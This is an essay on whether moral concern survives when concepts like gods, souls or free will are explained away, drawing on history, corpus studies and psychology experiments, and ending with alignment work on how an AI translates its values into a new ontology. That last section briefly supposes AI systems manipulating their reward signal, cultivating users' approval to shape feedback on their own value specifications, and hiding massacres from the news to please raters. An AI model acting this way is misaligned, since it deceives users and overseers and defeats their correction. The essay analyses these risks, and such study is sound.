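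The prayers lapsed, as predicted, but concern for graves and wills has survived in part. Digging up a body without permission is still a crime in England, and courts still enforce most wills. But the law limits how long the dead can control their property. The burden on the living probably explains this limit, since less and less property would be free for anyone else to use if every dead person's instructions applied for ever. Concern for the dead also didn't stop Europeans from grinding up Egyptian mummies, which had no relatives nearby to object, to make paint.

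### The narrowing circle

In the essay, Gwern Branwen uses the examples of gods and the dead to argue against a popular view of history. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that our ability to reason has spread moral concern from family and tribe to nation and race, and is spreading it to all humanity and to animals. Branwen objects that this story counts every addition to the circle but leaves out the beings people stopped believing in, so it would show expansion whatever had happened.

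Branwen adds that even believers now treat their gods lightly. Icelanders may delay a building project for the sake of elves, but they eventually go ahead with it, and few Christians feel obliged to give all their property to the church, as Acts describes the first Christians doing. In these cases, people have stopped acting on a duty without giving up the belief behind it.

An obvious reply is that nobody was hurt when the sacrifices to Pan stopped. If Pan does not exist, he has no interests to neglect. The people who stopped sacrificing to him had only corrected a mistake of fact, like the people in Lewis's example who stopped believing in witches.

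This reply is right about Pan, but it also weakens the case for expansion. If removing gods for factual reasons does not narrow the circle, then adding lobsters because of new evidence that they feel pain does not widen it. Someone who counts only changes of principle can still include Bentham's argument that suffering matters whoever suffers, but must leave out every case in which people merely learned that a being could suffer.

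Another reply is that a circle is the wrong picture. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* contrasts Singer's view, on which everyone's comparable interests count equally, with the more common view that strangers and animals count for something but less than family. Both views can include exactly the same beings. It also points out that women were almost always treated as having some moral standing. If so, much of moral history has been about how much a being counts, and a list of who is inside the circle leaves that out. This is a problem for Branwen as well as for Singer.

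Branwen also has examples that do not depend on the supernatural, such as prisoners. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. But we would need evidence that earlier societies cared more about prisoners to show that the circle has narrowed, and those societies often flogged or tortured them. The treatment of infants has changed in both directions. Early Roman law required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn, and Christians later banned infanticide. Branwen asks whether we should speak of a "shifting circle", and the evidence supports that better than steady widening or narrowing.

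### How far the comparison can be trusted

Branwen's argument raises a problem for the best predictor in the table. Whether people can identify a victim "without the theory" depends on what we count as theory. An Athenian would have said that Pan was easy to identify, since a messenger had just spoken to the god. We rely on our own beliefs about what exists when we say that the Athenians needed a theory to see Pan but that we need none to see a sick child, so the predictor may partly restate which beliefs won.

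We also have to judge the outcomes by today's science and morality, as when we call the neglect of fresh air a mistake and the end of witch-hunting an improvement. Scholars' standards for such judgements change too. Sauer and colleagues recall that for much of the twentieth century, people saw their loss of belief in moral progress as a sign of moral progress.

There are also only six cases for six predictors, so some predictor would probably fit well by chance, especially if we can divide a case into parts after seeing how it turned out. Suicide and the dead test the predictors only weakly, because we already knew those outcomes too. The cases are not independent either. Most come from the same few Christian countries in the same few centuries, and Abernethy defended the vital force partly because it supported belief in the soul. Evidence from China or India, where duties to ancestors and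 sacred animals lasted much longer, might change the results.

People have also remembered these cases because they were dramatic or because someone wrote about them. Concerns that faded without anyone remarking on them are missing from the table, and they may have followed a different pattern.

### Counting moral words

Counts of words in old books avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to choose which episodes to study. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, traced 304 moral words and word stems through Google's collection of English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They took the words from a dictionary based on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity. Purity covers both holiness and contagion. They expressed each word's yearly frequency as a percentage of its peak,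 and averaged these percentages across each set of words.

General moral words such as "good", "evil" and "wrong" became much less common until about 1980 and then recovered sharply. Purity words did the same. Harm words declined gently until about 1960, apart from rises around the two world wars, and rose steeply from about 1980. Words for group loyalty increased throughout the century, and authority words peaked in the late 1960s.

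Harm words and purity words tended to rise and fall together over the whole period, with a correlation of 0.37. If writers had moved their concern from sanctity to suffering, harm words should instead have become more common as purity words became rarer. Both sets rose after 1980. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* also suggests a late revival, since American books of the twenty-first century use phrases about the virtues of authority much more than books of the 1970s did.

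Wheeler and colleagues caution that the collection reflects what publishers printed rather than what most people read, may contain a growing share of scientific writing, and mixes books from different countries. The frequencies of their fairness words also did not rise and fall together, so the results for fairness mean little.

Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, studied 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. Jetter calculated the share of words about care and fairness, which can apply to anyone, and subtracted the share about group loyalty and authority. The difference fell in all six, by two to three standard deviations between the first decade and the last. In American English, care and fairness words fell from 0.39 to 0.33 per cent of all words, and loyalty and authority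 words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 per cent. The decline also appears in novels, so the growth of scientific publishing does not fully explain it. Jetter (2026) found the same decline in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books.

*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) found the opposite trend in English. Word embeddings represent each word as a position in a mathematical space, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. The study measured whether 84 words for relatives, allies, marginalised people, outsiders, animals and features of nature were closer to words such as "care" and "sympathy" or to words such as "indifference" and "neglect". Between the 1830s and the 1990s, they moved closer to the words for concern. The change was greatest for marginalised people, but modest overall and much smaller than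 the gap in concern between relatives and outsiders.

Both results can be true, because Jetter counted how often people use moral words, while Leach and colleagues measured which beings people apply them to. Writers could mention compassion less often but connect it with dogs and beggars more often when they do. The beings a moral word is applied to are better evidence of where concern goes than how often the word appears. Jetter's group words also include "group" itself, which has many uses unrelated to loyalty.

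Jetter also compared moral words with religious ones. In American English, religious words fell from about one word in 100 to one in 435. From year to year, when religious words became more common, words about group loyalty and authority tended to become rarer. These are only correlations, but they don't support the idea that people who write less about religion write more about what they owe to everyone.

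The psychologist Nick Haslam, who also worked on the study of twentieth-century books, has found that concepts of harm have widened, which he calls *concept creep*. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* uses bullying as an example. In the 1970s, psychologists defined it as repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. They now also apply the word to new kinds of cases, such as adults at work (a "horizontal" change), and to milder cases, such as single incidents (a "vertical" change).

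*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a study of about 800,000 summaries of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. "Addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more common, and some broadened in meaning. "Addiction", for instance, became less closely tied to drugs and more to behaviour such as gaming. The evidence that such words now cover milder cases is weaker. According to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), studies of anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma have had mixed results.

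Concept creep can spread moral concern without any change of theory. People apply the same word to new cases and its moral force carries over, though some of that force may be lost. Haslam and others have argued both that broader concepts help people recognise serious harms and that they make harm seem trivial.

Newer methods try to measure the moral standing of concepts over time. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used word embeddings to estimate whether writers in each period treated a concept such as slavery as a moral matter, and if so, as right or wrong. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 20,000 concepts in 150 years of American texts. Its model predicts how often people would respond to a word with a moral term, as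 many people respond to "smoking" with "bad".

The model's estimates correlated at about 0.67 with the answers of real people tested between 2011 and 2018. That is a good result for the present, but we can't check estimates for 1850 against the answers of people living then. The model also rated names of diseases as more morally loaded and more negative than randomly chosen words, so people evidently kept moralising about illness after they stopped blaming witches for it.

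Many of these studies also share the blind spot that Branwen complains of. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, for example, starts from a dictionary of moral words in current English, with about 210 words for each kind of concern. A modern list is likely to leave out words such as "simony" (the sin of selling church offices), which once named serious wrongs but now mean nothing to most people. Studies that use such lists can trace the history of the concerns we still have, but tend to miss the ones that disappeared.

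## Experiments and surveys: what people do when a concept is explained away

Historical cases and word counts rarely show whether a change in belief caused a change in concern. Experiments can give better evidence of this, and surveys can compare people whose religions teach different things about the self.

### Buddhists who deny the self

According to Buddhist teaching, people fear death because they believe they have a lasting self, and they will be less afraid and more generous once they see that they have none. Parfit expected much the same of people who accepted reductionism. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this prediction on Tibetan monastics in training in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked 30 senior monastic scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

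A sample of 520 people rated how connected they would be, in traits such as personality, beliefs and ambitions, to the person they expected to be in a week, a year and five years. The scale ran from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Every monastic rated the five-year connection 0. All 520 also said how far they agreed that some core of the self never changes. Larger samples answered a questionnaire on fear of death (1,585 people) and a question about sharing medicine (1,181 people).

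| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Say that having no lasting self helps them face death | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
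| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | as above | as above | 9% | 3.33 | 31% |
| The scholars' ideal Buddhist | not asked | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | not asked |

For the medicine question, participants imagined that they had six months to live and held the only dose of a drug that would give them six more. They chose ten times between keeping the drug and giving it to a stranger with the same disease, who would gain anything from a month or less to more than five years. Nearly three-quarters of the monastics kept the drug every time.

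The monastics denied the self more firmly than any other group, feared its destruction most, and were the least willing to give up part of their lives for someone else. Their greater fear appeared only on the four questions about the destruction of the self, although the paper's abstract describes it as a greater fear of death. On the whole questionnaire, which also covered worries such as punishment after death and the effect on their families, they scored about the same as most other groups.

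This was a survey, so the monastics may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to doctrine. Lay Tibetans are the best comparison for the fear result, but nobody asked them or the Bhutanese about the medicine, so it is unclear whether the refusals came from Buddhism, monastic life or something else. The monastics may have been more honest, or may have thought they would do more good than a stranger.

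The question about coping with death is also hard to interpret. Two-thirds of the Hindus said the idea that no self stays the same helped them cope, though they believed in an unchanging core about as strongly as Americans did, so some people evidently tick a comforting statement without believing it. The fear questionnaire ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", the reverse of the scale for the core self. If the monastics missed this and answered backwards, their 5.74 would really be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But one group seems unlikely to have misread the scale so much more than the others, and a misreading would not explain the medicine result.

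Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics believe the doctrine but have not absorbed it deeply enough to change how they feel. People who remember their first kiss feel that it happened to *them*, however much they have changed since. The Tibetan saint Milarepa presumably denied having a lasting self, but in his autobiography he describes his grief at finding his mother's bones much as anyone else would. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate one that only long meditation can remove, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

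This would explain why the monastics were no less afraid than other people, but not why they were more afraid. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine does weaken the belief that the self continues from one life to the next. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, but they may not have expected to be the same self in the next life. Death would then end the only self they felt they had. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing results that astonished them, so it still needs a separate test.

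### Giving away a future self's money

An earlier set of experiments came closer to what Parfit predicted. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013), in *Selfless giving*, told people they had a one-in-four chance of winning $6, payable in either a week or a year. Participants decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to Save the Children.

In the first study, of 125 people recruited online, those who expected to change more over the next year gave more of the money due in a year. The correlation between expecting to stay the same and giving was weak (−0.26), and there was no correlation for money due in a week. In the second, 155 people read about research suggesting either that people's characteristics change over time or that they stay the same. They also had to think of either two reasons why their own identity would stay stable, which is easy, or ten, which is hard enough to raise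 doubts. The people led to expect change gave significantly more of the money due in a year, but no more of the money due in a week. A third study, which used only the reading, found the same pattern among 140 people originally recruited as students at Columbia University.

The third study also showed that people who expected to change cared less about their own future. When repeatedly offered a smaller sum tomorrow or a larger one in a year, they chose to wait about 18 times on average, compared with about 22 times for those who expected to stay the same. This suggests that they gave more to charity because they cared less about their future selves, who would otherwise get the money. Since whatever a participant did not keep went to the charity, these experiments cannot show whether concern for strangers grew.

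In the fourth study, 68 people divided imaginary sums of money between a friend now and themselves years later. Averaged over all the participants, the amounts closely followed how much more connected they felt to the friend than to their future selves (a correlation of 0.71). Within a single person's choices, the correlation was much weaker, typically 0.10 or 0.34 depending on which task came first.

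Shaun Nichols worked on both projects, and their results do not have to conflict. The Americans learned that their characteristics would change, which is compatible with continuing to exist, and the most they could lose was $6. The monastics were thinking about death. They had also learned a doctrine that their teachers expected them to affirm, so their answers about the self may be weaker evidence of how they felt than a small shift in an American's rating. If so, a person's concern for the future follows their feeling of connection more closely than their theory of the self, and a new theory will change that concern only if it also changes how connected they feel.

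### Telling people that they have no free will

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had thirty students read passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read an argument that free will is an illusion, and the rest read a passage that did not mention free will. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The experimenters said that a fault in the program would display each answer unless the student pressed the space bar in time. Students who had read the argument against free will let the answers appear more often. In a second experiment, students who had read statements against free will paid themselves more for their results on an unsupervised test.

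In 2014, Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that people who had read Crick's argument recommended about five years in prison for an imaginary killer, while people who had not read it recommended about ten. If both findings were right, people who lost their belief in free will would become less honest but also less vengeful. Eliminativists such as Caruso and Pereboom could welcome the drop in vengefulness but would have to worry about the drop in honesty.

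Other researchers then had trouble repeating the results. A large project to replicate psychology experiments found no effect on cheating, and several later teams also found none. One team suspected that the text was too hard and the questionnaire too unreliable. They gave 621 people either the existing materials or improved ones, and the improvements made no difference.

Genschow, Cracco, Schooler and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading or watching arguments against free will lowered belief in it by a Hedges' *g* of 0.29, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. This means that a randomly chosen person who met the arguments would have a weaker belief than a randomly chosen person who did not about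 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was smaller in experiments that measured belief at the end of the session than in those that measured it straight away.

Across the experiments on cheating, aggression, prejudice and unhelpfulness, the estimated increase in bad behaviour was moderate (*g* = 0.33) before Genschow and colleagues corrected for publication bias, and zero afterwards. The effects were large in small experiments but slight or absent in large ones, as we would expect if researchers had left unpublished the small experiments that found no effect. The effects on cheating and punishment, taken separately, were not statistically significant even before the correction.

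Belief in free will may still affect conduct. There were only eight experiments on cheating and nine on punishment, too few for the correction to be reliable. A separate analysis of the published and unpublished results found no clear evidence for or against an effect. The arguments also hardly changed people's beliefs, so they were unlikely to change behavior. Still, the meta-analysis removes most of the evidence for the alarming prediction. Lawrence's opponents in the Court of Chancery made much the same prediction about readers of his book.

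Experimenters have also found no effect on behavior unrelated to morality. *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* (2022) reports that weakening participants' belief in free will produced no change in how well they picked up a hidden pattern in a reaction-time task.

It is also unclear which belief the arguments weaken. Genschow and colleagues report that the arguments reduce belief in dualism, the view that the mind is something more than the body, about as much as they reduce belief in free will. In a survey in the United States and Singapore, *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, more than three-quarters of people thought the mind or soul was not physical, or at least could not be reduced to the brain. A similar share thought that free will requires an immaterial soul. So a reader of Crick may start to doubt the soul and, as a result,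 believe less in free will. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) systematically reviews studies of what ordinary people mean by free will.

### Neuroscience and the soul

In two experiments, Preston, Ritter and Hepler (2013), in *Neuroscience and the soul*, had participants read about research on the brain. Belief in the soul fell when the text gave a strong explanation of how the brain produces some part of the mind, and rose when it stressed what neuroscience could not yet explain.

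People in these experiments seem to have used the soul to explain what science could not, as Abernethy used the vital force. A belief held for that reason should weaken as science explains more. But people also attach moral concern to the soul, and Preston and colleagues measured belief in the soul rather than what people thought they owed to one another. Their result is therefore evidence about whether people give up an explanatory concept, but not about what happens to their moral concern afterwards.

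Experiments of this kind also often rely on students, who may have little belief in the soul to lose. In one experiment in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, a 2025 study of whether people are dualists without realising it, 66 of the 80 participants were Northeastern University students. On average, participants rejected the idea that the mind is distinct from the body and were neutral about an afterlife. Most Americans believe people have both a soul and a body, so a text that leaves students like these unmoved might still disturb the general public.

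### Mental disorder: less blame, more fear

Biological explanations of mental disorder are a better test of moral concern, because experimenters have measured several attitudes towards the same person. Many campaigners hoped that people would stop blaming someone for depression or schizophrenia once they learned it was a brain disease.

*The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined 28 experiments in which people read either a biological explanation of a disorder, such as genes or brain chemistry, or a different account. The biological explanations reduced blame (*g* = −0.32) but made people more pessimistic about recovery (*g* = 0.26). According to *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018), people in the same experiments also came to see patients as more dangerous, but were no less willing to have social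 contact with them. In surveys, people who accepted biological explanations did want more distance from patients, but surveys cannot show that the explanations caused this.

In *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, Loughman and Haslam then looked only at explanations that mention the brain or nervous system, in case genetic explanations were responsible for the harm. In the experiments, brain explanations again increased pessimism and fear. They also increased the desire for distance, though that result rests on only three experiments. Loughman and Haslam found no link with reduced blame, but their estimate of −0.24 is not far from the earlier figure. It comes from only four experiments, and its margin of error runs from a large reduction in blame to a small increase, so brain explanations may well reduce blame about as much as other biological ones.

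Haslam and Kvaale attribute the pattern to two inferences. People who think that a patient can't control the disorder have less reason to hold the patient responsible for it. But people also tend to think that members of a category share a hidden, permanent essence, and they can easily imagine a faulty gene or brain as that essence. Patients then seem like a different kind of person, unlikely to recover and hard to predict. The biology does not imply any of this, since brains change and many patients recover.

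Professionals respond similarly. In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) ran three studies with 132, 105 and 106 American clinicians, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. The clinicians read short descriptions of imaginary patients, followed by either a biological explanation of the symptoms or one based on the patient's life history. They then rated how well words such as "warm", "compassionate" and "sympathetic" described their feelings.

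Clinicians felt less empathy for patients when their symptoms were explained by biology than when they were explained by life history. This held for schizophrenia, social phobia, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and for both medical doctors and other therapists. In the third study, every patient had both kinds of explanation, and clinicians still felt less empathy when the biological information predominated. Clinicians also expected psychotherapy to work less well when the explanation was biological. The life histories were generally no more upsetting to read, so distress does not explain the difference in empathy.

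The comparison does not show that a biological explanation reduces clinicians' empathy below what they would feel with no explanation, because learning what has happened to people may make others warm to them. Lebowitz and Ahn also did not measure blame, and reading a paragraph about an imaginary patient is a poor substitute for meeting a real one. But their results suggest that the fall in blame in other studies need not come with greater sympathy. In an earlier experiment, judges gave a convicted man a shorter sentence when they read a biological explanation of his psychopathy, and they may have done so without feeling warmer towards him.

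People who explain away someone's fault can therefore stop blaming that person and still not want them nearby. The same may happen where villagers mistake the symptoms of dementia for witchcraft. A medical explanation would clear an old woman of malice, which could save her life, but her neighbours might still not visit her.

### Minutes and centuries

These experiments are a limited guide to the decline of belief in witches or souls because they changed so little. Participants read for a few minutes, shifted their opinions slightly, and returned to families, churches and courts that worked as before. A student who doubted free will for an afternoon could still fail a course for cheating. In the historical cases, lawyers and officials were rewriting the rules while beliefs changed.

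The experimenters also usually took away a belief without offering a replacement. Crick's readers were told that free will was an illusion, but not what else might make a person answerable for a crime. People who gave up the soul, by contrast, already had Locke's concept of a person to put in its place. An experiment on carry-over would need at least three groups: one that keeps the old concept, one that loses it, and one that loses it but learns a replacement.

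Studies of longer periods have the opposite weakness. The monastics had trained for years and held very different beliefs about the self from everyone else, but they were not randomly assigned to monasteries. Loughman and Haslam cite evidence that between 1990 and 2006 the public increasingly accepted brain-based explanations of mental disorder, but became less accepting of people with schizophrenia and no more accepting of people with depression. These population-wide trends fit the experiments on fear and distance, but attitudes to schizophrenia could also have hardened for other reasons, such as news reports about violent patients.

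Short experiments are most useful against claims that people will change at once. They give no good reason to expect people to start cheating as soon as they hear that free will is an illusion. But they cannot rule out slower effects. Parents who no longer believe that anyone deserves praise or blame might raise their children differently, or legislators might gradually change what prisons are for. To detect such effects, researchers would have to follow people for years as they lost a belief and compare them with similar people who kept it. They could begin in Tibetan monasteries, where some novices go on to meditate for decades. Nichols and colleagues already want to know whether experienced meditators are less afraid of death.

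## How an AI might translate its values into a new picture of the world

Most people who read that free will is an illusion went on behaving as before, because they kept their feelings and habits. An artificial agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of a theory it has given up, and it might have nothing like those feelings and habits to fall back on.

### De Blanc's corridor

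Builders could try to avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the outside world. A reward signal only stands in for what they want, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. But if the goal is about the outside world, the agent has to translate it whenever its ontology changes.

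De Blanc's translation uses a map called φ (phi) from each state in the new ontology to the old states it resembles. A new state may resemble several old ones, so φ gives each a probability. Let U be the utility function on the old ontology. The agent then values a new state using U∘φ, which is the average of the old states' utilities weighted by those probabilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an action will do in the new model. It should be able to translate its situation into the old model, apply the old model's rule for that action, translate the result back, and be nearly right. The same should work in the other direction, which requires a second map from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.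 A program then adjusts both maps to minimise the total error:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here T₀ˣ is the old model's table of how states change under action x, and A₀ is its table of sensor readings. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the new model's tables. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, but the text describes this version.)

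De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the program was this:

| New place | Old place it counts as | New utility |
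|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

So the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The answer is this clear partly because the agent can see the ends. If φ matched the right end in the new model to any place but the right end in the old one, it would predict the wrong sensor reading.

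Places in the middle translate less cleanly. If the agent had valued the second place from the left, the new second place would get a utility of 1 and the new third place about 0.5, so the agent's concern would be split between them. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, but the new middle place comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

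### Souls, dogs and witches

The same method can go wrong when a moral category depends on a marker. Suppose, in an example that is not from de Blanc's paper, that the old ontology has two kinds of being, "ensouled" with utility 1 and "automaton" with utility 0. The marker is speech, as in Descartes's test. Ensouled beings always answer when spoken to, and automata never do. The new ontology has no souls, only beings that differ in how often they answer.

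For simplicity, this example uses only the second term of the formula, which compares sensor readings for the new beings. The old model predicts an answer exactly as often as the being is ensouled, so the fit is perfect when φ equals the rate of answering.

| Being | How often it answers | φ for "ensouled" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
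| Newborn baby | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Talking machine | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The other terms would change these figures, but they too depend only on sensor readings and on how states change. No term in the formula measures the capacity to suffer or any other reason for concern. Concern is still tied to the old marker, so the talking machine gets slightly more than the adult, and the baby gets none.

A richer old ontology could do better, but only because it already contained the right answer. An Aristotelian, who thought animals had souls that feel, would expect a hurt dog to cry out because it felt pain, so φ might match the dog to a being that feels. Descartes also expected a hurt dog to cry out, but he thought it was an automaton, so a map fitted to his theory would match the dog to something that doesn't feel.

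The program also chooses φ without using U, so it gives no extra weight to the distinctions that matter morally. It can't distinguish two states that produce the same readings and develop in the same way, even if only one contains pain. If Huxley was right that consciousness has no effect on behaviour, the method could never locate consciousness.

This also happens when a concept splits. *The Specification Trap* gives the example of an assistant that must get users' consent before it acts. At first, consent means explicit approval. Then the assistant learns to build emotional rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. The old concept covers both free approval and approval the assistant has cultivated. A map based on what approval looks like would give both full utility.

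The paper concludes that designers should never stop revising a specification of values as the system changes the world around it. That would help if the people revising it were independent of the system. But if the assistant has already won its users' trust, it may also have shaped their feedback on the new specification.

De Blanc's method also has difficulty dropping a concept. Suppose the old ontology includes "witch", and in the old model a witch always stays a witch. The third term of the formula requires the new model to reproduce this rule, so φ must map some new state, at least partly, to "witch". If it maps none, the new model gives zero probability to an outcome that is certain in the old model, and the divergence is infinite.

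The program will therefore choose any available alternative to concluding that there are no witches. It will label as a witch whoever best fits the old description, perhaps an old woman who lives alone and mutters at her neighbours. If φ gives her a weight of 0.3 for "witch" and 0.7 for "neighbour", and the utilities of these are −1 and 0, the program assigns her a utility of −0.3.

The method is therefore built to preserve the old concepts. If a designer removed the terms that require the new model to reproduce the old one, "witch" could end up referring to nothing, but so could "person", because nothing in the formula would protect one and not the other.

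### How people avoid the crisis

De Blanc asked how people handle such changes, and in 2012 the programmer Wei Dai answered that people mostly avoid them. Dai imagined a robot that collects loose coins around its owner's house. Its goal refers to everyday objects, so when a prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with particle physics, the goal no longer applies to anything in the model and the robot crashes.

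People who learn physics still think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate things, and use physics only for particular predictions. Because they don't replace their old picture of the world, they never have to decide which movements of particles make up a pain or a person.

Dai did not think that losing faith in God was a severe crisis either, though others often cite it as one. A believer's world contains God, the self, other people and matter, and removing God leaves the rest unchanged. Someone objected that a person who derives every duty from God's will would have no duties left. Dai doubted that anyone's values work like that, since believers often break what they take to be God's commands and so evidently care about other things too.

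The history of the soul supports Dai, because people who stopped believing in the soul still had the everyday idea of a person. But Dai doubted that relying on everyday ideas would work in a future where people have copies of themselves or merge into group minds. The everyday idea of being alive already fails to settle whether some patients on ventilators are alive.

Like people, an AI could keep a simple model for its values and a better one for its predictions, but it would still have to connect them. If it plans in terms of particles, it needs something like φ to tell which plans would hurt someone.

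Dai also raised the possibility that no principled translation exists, in which case some nihilism might be justified. Another participant in the discussion thought the problem was instead that too many translations would be acceptable. The rescue rule is an attempt to choose among them.

### Rescuing a value

In his Arbital essay on rescuing values, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a species that values warmth. The trouble begins when its members picture warmth as particles bumping into each other and feel nothing. Yudkowsky explains that their feelings are attached to a built-in picture of warmth, so a different picture of the same thing does not trigger them.

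Physicists discovered that heat consists of moving particles, not that heat doesn't exist. Someone who says "There is really no such thing as heat" is going beyond that discovery. The despair comes from an added claim about value, that nothing made of parts can matter. Yudkowsky rejects that claim and proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. One test is to ask what people would value if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to be upset by it.

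Yudkowsky admits that logic alone does not require an agent that cares about warmth to transfer that concern to moving particles. An agent that erases the concern is just as consistent, and neither agent would want to become the other. So the essay appeals to the intuitions of people who have not yet settled the matter and will probably not want to end up caring about nothing.

This weakens the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI will keep its concern for persons because dropping it would be irrational. It also makes the timing important, because an AI that could edit itself might remove the concern before anyone could object. Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that people can't edit their own minds, because someone who decides that nothing matters still has the old feelings and can be talked out of that view.

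The rule also needs a limit. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on its value. When they learn that it doesn't exist, Yudkowsky advises them to go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the false theory, and attach that feeling to what really exists. They shouldn't look for the next most similar fluid, which might be electricity.

This advice gives a better result in Descartes's case than the map φ. Most of his followers presumably pitied a howling dog before they learned the theory, and they could return to that pity. But going back may also discard moral principles that people had to learn. Yudkowsky suggests that people may have arrived at the principle that all thinking beings have rights partly through the false belief that God made all souls equal. Babies aren't born with that principle, and someone who kept only untaught feelings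 might care about a nearby dog but ignore a stranger abroad.

Yudkowsky considers several policies, such as keeping every moral theory that can survive without much stretching, or keeping only the original feelings, without choosing between them. One suggestion is to work out where each policy leads and let one person reject any horrifying results. Yudkowsky objects that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little later people would care about a glorious death in battle, and so would have rejected the future we prefer.

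### Diamonds and ghosts

These proposals assume that the agent can find the thing it used to value, or what that thing is made of, in its new picture of the world. Alignment theorists call this step *ontology identification*. A standard exercise that shows why it is hard is to describe a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, using unlimited computing power if necessary. The goal seems easy to define, because diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms.

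Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and design the agent to consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, it will look for an atomic world that could produce them. It might conclude that it is receiving signals from a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the computer and ignore the real carbon around it.

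A sensible agent would decide that what it called a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Nobody had a general formula for this step when the exercise was written, and it involves a judgement of value. For example, some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons, and the agent must decide whether diamonds made of them count. People face a similar question about chimpanzees once they think of a person as a brain with certain parts and abilities, since chimpanzees have some of these and lack others.

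The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it must first find them in its new ontology, so the same problem could arise for the concept "programmer".

The difficulty is greater when the AI has to serve someone else's values. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that people care about *latent variables*, which they infer using their model of the world but do not directly observe. For example, they want other people to be happy, not merely to look happy. An AI that learns from what people notice may get these values wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low rankings to worlds with mass graves in the news, and the AI learns to keep massacres out of the news.

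It would be better for the AI to optimise the latent variable itself, but that variable may exist only in the person's model. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI uses this person's model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own model, which contains no ghosts, it will have nothing to make happy. "Tree" is different, because trees share a pattern that an alien could discover and use to make predictions.

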